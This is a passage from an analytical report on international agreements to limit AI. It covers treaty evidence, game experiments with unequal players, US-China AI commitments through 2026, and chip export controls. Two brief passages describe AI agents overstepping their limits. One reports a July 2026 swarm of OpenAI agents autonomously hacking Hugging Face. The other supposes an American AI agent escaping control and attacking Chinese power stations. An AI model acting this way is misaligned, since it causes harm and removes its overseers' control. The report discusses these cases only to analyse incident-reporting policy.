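Even the evidence on punishment in general is unsettled. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025) examined 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018, focusing on how much the countries traded, how good their relations had been and how long the sanctions lasted. Scholars still disagreed about the size and even the direction of the main influences on success. Negotiators can learn from Hoffman's team that penalties may help, but not which penalties would work against a large economy.

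### What unequal states write into their agreements

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty register. One team of coders recorded the problem the states were trying to solve with each agreement, and another recorded its provisions.

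The opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that agreements between parties of very unequal power often have unequal rules for monitoring and punishment, but that weighted voting is uncommon even in these agreements. Powerful states therefore seem to protect themselves more often by limiting who can inspect or punish them than by taking extra votes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections follow the same pattern.

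Just over half the agreements in the sample provide for monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, which are probably the most similar to an agreement limiting AI, 63% give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Formal punishments appear in almost half of the economic and human rights agreements but are much rarer in security and environmental ones.

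In separate work, Koremenos found that states tend to leave punishments unwritten when their political systems differ widely and their military strength is very unequal. This lets them decide how to respond once they know the details of a breach. An AI agreement among the United States, China and smaller states would meet both conditions. If it followed the usual pattern, it would lack formal penalties, the one feature that Hoffman's team linked to success. As Stone's account of informal control at the IMF would predict, unwritten punishment also favours strong states, because a weak state can't easily organise it alone.

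Exit rules are formally more even-handed. The typical agreement in the sample allows withdrawal and has an end date, as do more than 80% of the economic agreements. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, which draws on a separate analysis of these organisations' founding treaties, reports that vetoes and exit clauses are more common when the founders are very unequal. Weak states wanted to be able to leave if stronger members outvoted them. An adviser to the US State Department thought the possibility of withdrawal would act "as a brake" on how strong states used their votes. Exit clauses also let a dominant state threaten to leave.

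Koremenos's sample includes only agreements that took effect. If strong states refused every draft that would have exposed them to inspection, those drafts would not appear in it. The sample can therefore show what unequal states have accepted, but not how often demands for inspection ended negotiations.

### When states leave

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, collected about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945, or roughly three a year. They found that nationalism at home was not the main driver. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other states had left. Neither factor depends on a state being powerful, so these results give no firm reason to think powerful states leave more often. When a large state does leave, however, it takes more money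 and influence with it and may encourage others to follow.

Their later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), extends the data to 198 states, 534 organisations and more than a century. It argues that states often use withdrawal to bargain for changes, and that leaving damages their reputation and their cooperation with others.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, a third as many withdrawals as the 2019 study had counted for all countries over about seventy years. The comparison is rough because some of the 66 are UN offices or informal groups that the study would not have counted. Still, all of these withdrawals were ordered by a single government with a nationalist programme. That doesn't contradict a finding about the past, but it makes the past a less reliable guide to what the United States will do next.

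### Buying votes

There is good evidence that dominant states pay weaker ones for political support. The UN Security Council has ten temporary members, which serve for two years. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid countries received during their terms with what the same countries received at other times. American aid rose by 59% and UN aid by 8% during their terms.

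For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million a year more from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. In years when the council dealt with important events, which Kuziemko and Werker identified from newspaper coverage, the increases were about $45 million and $8 million. Aid rose around the time of a country's election to the council and fell soon after its term ended, a pattern that a slow improvement in relations with Washington would not produce.

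The study measured payments and did not show that any country changed its vote. The council passes most resolutions unanimously, which leaves few close votes to test for an effect. Elections to the council are also not random. Later research found that populous countries win seats more often, although some regions take turns, which makes the timing closer to chance. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2015), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, found similar favours at the IMF, where temporary council members received loans with about 30% fewer conditions.

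These payments were small and went from the strongest state to weaker ones. The United States could probably afford to pay many times as much for votes in an AI organisation, which would reduce the protection that a double majority gives to small members. The aid studies give no evidence that small states could buy American restraint in the same way.

### How few dominant states the samples contain

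The IMF data contain 3,100 yearly observations, of which the United States can account for at most 31, or 1%. If the commitment reduced the chance of restrictions by 24 percentage points everywhere else and had no effect on the United States, the average reduction would still be almost 24 points. The United States accepted Article VIII in 1946, long before the data begin, so the data can't show whether its behavior then changed.

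Matching has a similar limit. Simmons and Hopkins found suitable comparisons for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories and left out the rest. The United States would be even harder to match, because no other state resembles it in wealth, military strength and influence over the organisation that makes the rules. Researchers can compare American decisions with one another, but the country has made only a few major ones in arms control, each under different circumstances.

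Koremenos's sample includes more cases of inequality, but most agreements between a stronger and a weaker state do not involve a superpower. A regional power that breaks an agreement may have to answer to a larger state, while the United States and China mostly have to answer only to each other. None of these samples includes agreements to limit frontier AI, because none has yet taken effect. The closest precedents, arms control agreements between leading powers, are few and belong to a field in which Hoffman's team found no measurable effect overall. Estimates of how much an AI agreement would restrain the United States or China therefore have to rely mainly on each country's interests and past decisions, with the statistical averages as a weak starting point.

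## Laboratory games, surveys and simulations with unequal players

Experimenters can isolate the effect of inequality because they choose at random which players will be rich or strong. They then pay the players according to the results and compare how well the groups cooperate. Researchers can't isolate this effect using records of past treaties, because strong and weak states also differ in other ways.

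Many of these experiments use a *public goods game*. Each player receives money and chooses how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 20 points each, and every point in the fund pays 0.4 points to each of them. A player who gives a point gets only 0.4 back, but the group receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 points if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives.

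In a *threshold game*, contributions help only if their total reaches a target. If it falls short, the players may lose the money they kept. This version is closer to a disaster that a group can prevent only if enough members show restraint.

### Rich and poor players facing the same disaster

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), 240 students at a German university played a threshold game in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120 in total, there was a 50% chance that all six would lose whatever they had left.

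A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the poor players began the fourth round with €28 and the rich players with €40. In the equal groups it took €2 a round from everyone. Half of the groups could also exchange non-binding pledges about what each player planned to give, once before the fourth round and once after the seventh.

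| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, a gap as large as five successes versus two would arise by chance about one time in six even if inequality had no effect. The evidence that pledges helped the unequal groups is a little stronger, since chance alone would produce that result about one time in twelve.

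The rich players' early contributions mattered most. In the fourth round, the first in which anyone had a choice, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. By the end of the game, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each given about €20, including the money the computer took. In the failing groups, the poor had given €18.17 and the rich only €12.83. When asked afterwards, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more in the rounds where they had a choice.

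The rich players in the successful groups were generous by the standards of the bargaining models. When the free choices began, the group still needed €84, or €28 from each pair of one rich and one poor player. If nobody gave anything, a rich player could expect to keep €20 on average and a poor player €14. Both would therefore gain from a deal in which the rich player paid between €14 and €20 of the €28. A hard bargainer would have offered little more than €14, but these players paid about €20. That left them with about as much as they could expect from giving nothing, but without the risk of losing everything.

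Other threshold games have produced different results. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), poorer players gave 67.8% of their money in successful groups and 40.0% in unsuccessful ones. Richer players gave 49.4% and 40.6%, so success depended more on sacrifices by the poor. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), every group reached its target, whether or not its members began equal. Inequality can therefore make success harder without preventing it. The poor players in the German experiment may have been less willing to make up for the rich because they had already paid €12 each while the rich had paid nothing.

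In all these games a single disaster threatens everyone, and no player can prevent it alone. A leading AI power might believe its own precautions could manage much of the danger, which would make it less willing to contribute to a deal than the rich students were.

### When inequality helps

Players can also differ in how much good their contributions do. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied this difference together with differences in wealth. In their two-player experiment, each player's contribution is multiplied by that player's *productivity*, and the two players split the total equally.

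They first worked out when two self-interested players could keep giving everything they have. Let e₁ and e₂ be the players' incomes in each round, r₁ and r₂ their productivities, and δ the chance that there will be another round. Player 1 has no reason to stop giving if

δ × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2) × e₁.

The right-hand side is what player 1 would save by keeping its money for one round. The left-hand side is what player 1 would lose in the next round if player 2 responded by giving nothing, multiplied by the chance that there is a next round. The same condition, with the numbers swapped, must hold for player 2.

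Suppose both players have a productivity of 1.6, but one has 75 units and the other 25. If the rich player contributes all 75 units, it gets 60 back and loses 15. It gains 20 from the poor player's contribution. Cooperation can therefore last only if the chance of another round is at least 15/20, or 0.75. The table applies the formula to all five versions of the experiment.

| Version | Player 1: income, productivity | Player 2: income, productivity | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Total payoff if both give everything |
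|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 1.6 | 50, 1.6 | 0.25 | 160 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 1.6 | 25, 1.6 | 0.75 | 160 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 1.9 | 50, 1.3 | 0.37 | 160 |
| Aligned: richer player more productive | 75, 1.9 | 25, 1.3 | 0.23 | 175 |
| Misaligned: richer player less productive | 25, 1.9 | 75, 1.3 | Impossible | 145 |

Giving more money to the more productive player makes cooperation both easier to sustain and more valuable. With these productivities, cooperation is easiest when the more productive player has about 69% of the money. Too much inequality still prevents cooperation, because the poorer player has too little to withhold. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation becomes impossible once one of them has more than 80% of the money. When the richer player is also the more productive one, the limit is about 93%. A split of seven to one, like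 the one between American and Chinese compute, gives the larger side 87.5%, which lies between the two limits.

The results of the online experiment, played by 203 pairs of people, largely matched these predictions. The aligned pairs produced the largest gains. Most of the richer players in those pairs gave the same proportion of their money as their partners, which meant giving three times as much. In the misaligned pairs, the richer player often gave only the same amount as the poorer one, and these pairs cooperated less.

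In an AI agreement, productivity would be how much danger a state removes by holding back a given amount of compute. If the most advanced systems cause most of the danger, American restraint is the most productive and the United States also has the most compute to hold back, as in the aligned case. If a less careful laboratory some way behind is more dangerous, the two kinds of inequality are misaligned.

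In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the experiment with more than 1,600 students in Beijing and added a threshold version. In the original version, aligned inequality again produced the largest gains, both in pairs and in groups of four. In the threshold version, groups with unequal incomes did worse even when the richer players were more productive.

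Wang and colleagues think many groups in the threshold game gave too little or too much in the early rounds because the players disagreed about how to share the burden. A rich player may think it fair for everyone to give the same amount, while a poor player may prefer that everyone give the same proportion. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (2023) also found that unequal incomes hurt coordination, and that it made little difference whether the richer player had two or three times as much as the poorer one.

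Negotiators would face a similar choice between a common limit on compute, which would require cuts mainly from the United States, and equal percentage cuts, which would preserve its lead. If safety depends on keeping total risk below some critical level, the threshold results suggest that a dispute over which formula to use could prevent an agreement that both sides want. Non-binding pledges succeeded in the German experiment, so exchanging planned limits before negotiating binding ones may help.

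### When one player can punish more

In the repeated-game model described earlier, a strong state is hard to deter because it loses less when cooperation breaks down. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) tested a different advantage, the ability to do more damage to others, in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*. Groups of four played a public goods game, saw what each member had given, and could then spend points to reduce one another's earnings. In the unequal groups, one member's punishment did more damage per point than anyone else's. The experiment compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones.

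The strong player could have raised or lowered cooperation. It could punish a free rider without help, which removes the temptation to leave punishment to someone else. But it also had less to fear from the others, so it might have stopped contributing, and others might then have copied it.

Overall, unequal groups cooperated as well and earned as much as equal groups with the same average strength of punishment. Nikiforakis and colleagues report that strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, punished more and ended up with more money. This suggests that superior power to punish need not make its holder cheat. The result doesn't contradict the repeated-game model, because the strong player had no better outside option than anyone else. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the case of a strong state that can also do well alone.

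### Who joins when others can stay out

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people will bind themselves to contribute when others can stay out and benefit anyway. At the University of Amsterdam, 164 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In the main versions, players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form it, which they could do only if the vote was unanimous. Members had to contribute all 20 of their points and share a running cost of 2 points. Outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

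The table shows the payoffs when each point contributed is worth 0.4 to every player and outsiders give nothing.

| Members | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20 |
| Two | 15 | 36 |
| Three | 23.3 | 44 |
| Four | 31.5 | n/a |

In an experiment with four players, 83% of the organisations that formed included all four. Barrett's model of environmental treaties would predict three members, because three players gain by forming an organisation without the fourth, and the fourth does best by staying out. When only three players volunteered, they formed the organisation 23% of the time. When all four volunteered, they formed it 69% of the time, rising to 94% in the last five rounds.

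The three volunteers each gave up 3.3 points by voting no, which denied the fourth player a gain of 24. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unfair outcomes. But the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so the volunteers could also have voted no to pressure the fourth player into joining next time.

The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In a second version, each point was worth 0.65 to every player, so even two members could profit. Contributions in that version rose only from 12.4 to 14.1 points, which could be due to chance, and 68% of the organisations that formed had four members. However, groups often failed to form an organisation. Volunteers formed one in 43% of cases in the first version and 61% in the second.

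The results imply that a dominant state that stays out of an agreement can't always count on others to go ahead without it. But the players in Amsterdam were identical, and each outsider needed the other three to cooperate, whereas a refusal by weaker states would hurt the United States less. Most governments also continued with the Paris Agreement after the United States left, the opposite of what the volunteers usually did.

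Other experiments give mixed support to the theory. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* found that few players joined when members had to do what was best for the coalition as a whole, as the theory predicts. But *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* found that coalitions grew when the public good was worth more, while in Barrett's model coalitions are large mainly when there is little to gain. A review of the field, *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, identifies the cost of the institution, the remaining temptation to free-ride and the lack of chances to learn as the main obstacles.

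Members could also try to hold a coalition together by changing how they share its gains. *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) studied such an allocation rule experimentally. The Amsterdam payoffs show the limits of transfers between members. A coalition of all four players has 126 points to share, but each member could get 44 by leaving if the other three carried on. Matching that for all four would take 176 points, so no division of the gains could remove every member's temptation to leave. The groups that included everyone held together for some other reason, whether fairness or the fear that the others would give up.

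### What voters will support

Governments also have to consider what their voters will accept. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States. Each respondent saw four pairs of hypothetical agreements and chose one from each. The survey varied each feature of the agreements at random, so the choices show how much each feature mattered.

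| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that a respondent chose it |
|---|---|
| Costs 1% of GDP instead of 0.5% | −10 points |
| Costs 2% of GDP instead of 0.5% | About −25 points |
| Has 80 member countries instead of 20 | +9 points |
| Has 160 member countries instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Shares costs by current emissions instead of charging only rich countries | +5 to +7 points |
| Has a medium penalty for missing targets instead of none | −2 points |
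| Has a high penalty instead of none | −5 points |

Respondents liked an agreement about equally well if rich countries paid more than poor ones, as long as poor countries paid something. A low penalty made an agreement more popular in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States. In the American version, a low penalty would have cost the average household roughly $11 a month and a high one about $43. Respondents also preferred that an independent commission, rather than their own governments, do the monitoring.

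The preference for wide membership is encouraging for an AI agreement that includes both leading powers. Respondents also favoured agreements that covered a larger share of world emissions, although this mattered less than the number of countries. In AI, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover more than 80% of the compute added since 2022, but it would have only two members. Voters might judge it by whether their country's main rival had joined, which the climate survey did not test. The survey also did not include China, where voters have less influence over the government.

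The size of the cost effect is hard to generalize to other subjects. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* used the same method in April 2021 to ask 1,751 Americans about agreements to vaccinate the world. Support fell by 18 points when the cost rose from $1 per household to $20. In the climate survey, support was only 10 points lower at a cost of 1% of GDP, or $107 per household per month, than at half that cost. People probably judge a price partly by the other prices they see, so neither survey can show how much Americans would pay for limits on AI.

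### From students to governments

The players in Amsterdam earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours and faced no electoral risk from the result. Hilbe, who worked on three of the experiments above, told Nautilus that "by solving the simple model, we don't solve the climate change problem". The aim is to understand the logic of a problem in its simplest form.

Some features of these games probably make cooperation look too easy. The computer showed players what others had given, and in Amsterdam it also enforced members' promises. The parties to an AI agreement would have to detect secret training runs, and the agreement would have to survive changes of government. Other features may make cooperation look too hard. The German students could exchange only two rounds of numbers, while diplomats can bargain for years, link AI to other issues and explain why they object to a proposal.

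Some evidence links behaviour in such games to views on foreign policy. Bechtel and Scheve also asked their respondents to play a small public goods game for gift cards. Those who gave more when their partner gave more were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries joined a climate agreement. These people may therefore expect reciprocity both from a partner in a game and from other states in a treaty, although a government doesn't have to follow their wishes.

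Role-playing exercises are closer to actual negotiations but give up much of the experimenter's control. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their durability. Facilitators' observations can reveal problems that a simple game leaves out, such as the theft of a rival's models or a sudden crisis. They can't show how often real agreements would fail, because the outcomes also depend on the designers' assumptions about how quickly AI will advance and what each team can do.

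## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had made several public commitments to each other about AI. None is a treaty, and none limits the compute or the models that either country may build.

### From Bletchley to Lima

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 others and the European Union, at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them. Each government could choose its own policies, so signing required no concession from either power. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It signed the declaration at the following one, in Paris in February 2025, but the United States refused to.

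American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest commitment from these meetings because both governments published it in almost the same words.

The Lima statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons called for little change from either country. The Biden administration had already adopted that policy in 2022, and neither country had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision. The statement does not cover the warning systems that inform the decision, so an AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack could still lead a person to order a launch. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see who or what makes the decision.

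### The September dialogue and incident channel

The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. Trump and Xi discussed a new official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The new dialogue's first session took place in New York that September as part of a round of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who manages China's economic policy, led the trade talks.

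Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. Afterwards, both governments announced they would continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The two governments' announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said they would resume "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House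 said China had agreed to do the same, but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A binding rule on "SI" would therefore need to define the term, because it could otherwise be read to cover every chatbot or no existing system.

Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or how quickly a warning must follow an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said only that the United States had proposed notification of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

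In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers, including Chinese laboratories, share AI models. The September announcement leaves unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing of such an incident, or could have waited until it knew the cause. The US government would also have depended on OpenAI for the facts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are a missing element of the plan.

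A channel between the two governments is useful only if officials answer it, and Chinese officials have not always done so. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

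Some warnings would be in the sender's own interest. If an American AI agent escaped control and attacked Chinese power stations, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that the attack was not an act of war, so the channel would need no outside enforcement. A government would have less reason to report a laboratory accident that harmed nobody abroad. It would gain little by reporting the accident and would reveal a weakness, and perhaps how advanced the laboratory was. If it kept quiet, the other side might never find out.

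### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The public accounts of what they agreed on AI vary more than those from September:

| Speaker | What he said about AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | Both leaders think it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they "didn't get into the definition" |
| Bessent, to CNBC | Both agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
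| Xi, in the Chinese account | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

Trump's remarks come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It reports that Xi urged human control, but not that the two leaders agreed to it. The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. The public evidence for the wider military commitment is one American official's description.

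Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version could prohibit drones that choose their own targets, and also automatic missile defences that have to fire within seconds. The second would change almost nothing, because governments don't launch major operations without a human order. "Involved" is also vague, since it would cover an officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets an hour.

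Bessent had said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the first of these steps to deal directly with how companies develop frontier models. But neither his account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese one mentions one, or a separate session of the dialogue.

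### What the commitments cost and how to check them

| Commitment | Cost to each side | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify shared risks (2023) | None | Only through published policies |
| Keep nuclear decisions under human control (2024) | Almost none | No |
| Hold an AI dialogue (September 2026) | Officials' time | Yes |
| Report AI incidents (September 2026) | Embarrassment and loss of secrecy | Only if the incident comes to light some other way |
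| Adopt "minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Unknown until someone defines them | Not yet |
| Involve humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Almost none for major operations, high for all decisions | Hardly, because the safeguard is a procedure inside a military command |

None of these six commitments has a published penalty. A government that discovered a breach could complain in public, suspend the dialogue or retaliate in trade. The commitments are all shallow, so full compliance with them would be weak evidence that either power would accept a limit on training.

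### Why each side wants some limits but not others

Both governments have reason to fear AI accidents and misuse, because an out-of-control system or an AI-assisted terrorist attack could harm either country, whoever built the model. But both also expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

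Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 show that tension. In September he said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and after agreeing to the incident channel he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. In Shenzhen he supported minimum guardrails but rejected strong regulation on the same day. These positions are compatible if he wants protection from accidents without slowing development, which would rule out a cap on training runs.

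American companies use a similar argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States and the world. OpenAI also slowed its work that month. This suggests fear of China doesn't prevent all restraint, though it may limit how long a company or government would hold back alone.

The Chinese government treats AI as a source of growth for an economy with a shrinking workforce. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. Xi has called for AI that serves people's well-being and stays under human control, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September visit that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent its misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).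 But Beijing objects to measures that would stop it catching up. A freeze at present levels of compute would make its disadvantage permanent, while a limit on dangerous uses would leave its growth plans largely intact.

Some Chinese commentators also doubt American motives, according to Asia Times. They think Washington sought the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The compute figures don't support that fear, but the short gap between the two countries' best models makes it easier to understand. If Chinese officials share the commentators' view, they may treat an American safety proposal as an attempt to slow China down.

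### Export controls as a bargaining asset

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for safety terms, and it has already used technology controls to bargain over other matters.

In July 2025 the United States reversed a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip weaker than the H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. That autumn the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Both suspensions are part of a trade truce that now runs until January 2027.

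The published results of the 2026 meetings include no comparable exchange for AI safety. None of the eight outcomes Xinhua listed in September mentions chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. The United States had refused to relax the controls further, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese government said that China had offered safety terms in return. The two sides may have discussed such a trade privately.

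China did not cancel the AI talks over the new restrictions, although it had suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments therefore seem able to discuss AI safety while they fight over chips, at least when the safety commitments require little of either side. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still expect the restrictions to strain the relationship.

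It is uncertain how much China would concede in exchange for chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of several hundred thousand smuggled chips suggests that Chinese companies badly want American hardware. Beijing may be willing to give up computing power now to avoid depending on a supplier that can cut it off. In that case, permission to buy more H200s would be a weak incentive, and the United States would have to offer better chips or a promise of lasting access.

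Better chips would give China still more computing power, and the United States could not take them back after a breach. Future presidents could reverse a promise of lasting access with a new regulation. Divisions inside the government make any offer even less credible. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Lutnick's over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen.

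Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips. An American company could let Chinese customers use a data centre abroad, watch for large training runs and cut off access if China broke the agreement. This would resemble the regular sharing of technology in Stafford and Trager's model. China would have to accept being monitored and depending on an American supplier. The restrictions of November 16 make such access harder to offer, so Washington has given up one of its more flexible incentives, at least for now.

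### A first step, or a promise China will break?

Optimists argue that the two governments have to start with something easy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other to have an incident channel, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that regular contact between officials could make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

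Some evidence supports this view. In six months the two governments went from discussing a dialogue to holding one, announcing a channel and talking about military uses. If Bessent's account is accurate, they have also extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But the range of topics has grown faster than the governments' obligations. The 2024 Geneva dialogue also looked like a beginning, and more than two years passed before the next official AI talks. Harjani expects the channel to do little to reduce competition.

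Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg, who wrote in July 2026, expect China to cheat. The current commitments can't test that prediction, because they contain almost nothing to cheat on. China's conduct under other agreements is more informative:

- **Commercial hacking.** In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.
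- **Trade.** Under a deal signed in January 2020, China bought less than 60% of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Customs data made it obvious, but the United States imposed no new penalty.
- **Ozone.** China acted against its illegal CFC-11 producers after scientists had detected the emissions.

This record supports the critics' distrust, though it doesn't show that China always cheats. It also suggests that detecting violations is not enough without a response.

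American officials also point to distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through their outputs, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. Even if it is true, the companies broke no promise that Beijing had made to Washington on AI. Chip smuggling violates American export law, but it did not break any such promise either. Both are evidence of how hard Chinese companies will work to catch up, and a treaty would have to withstand that pressure.

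China has its own reasons to expect bad faith. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and in 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would stop the next US president from keeping China's concessions and restoring the chip controls.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could give the optimists better evidence there by publishing a list of reportable incidents, naming the offices that will respond on the channel, and agreeing to test it regularly. These steps would be easy and would not require either country to give up computing power, so failing to take them would be a bad sign for any agreement that required more.

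## What leverage other states have over the leading AI powers

Other governments have no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing, but they depend on decisions made in both capitals. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models, then reversed course less than three weeks later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give the sequence:

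| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic announces that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, will get Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws |
| June 9 | It releases two newer models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars all foreign nationals from both new models |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
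| June 30 | It lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

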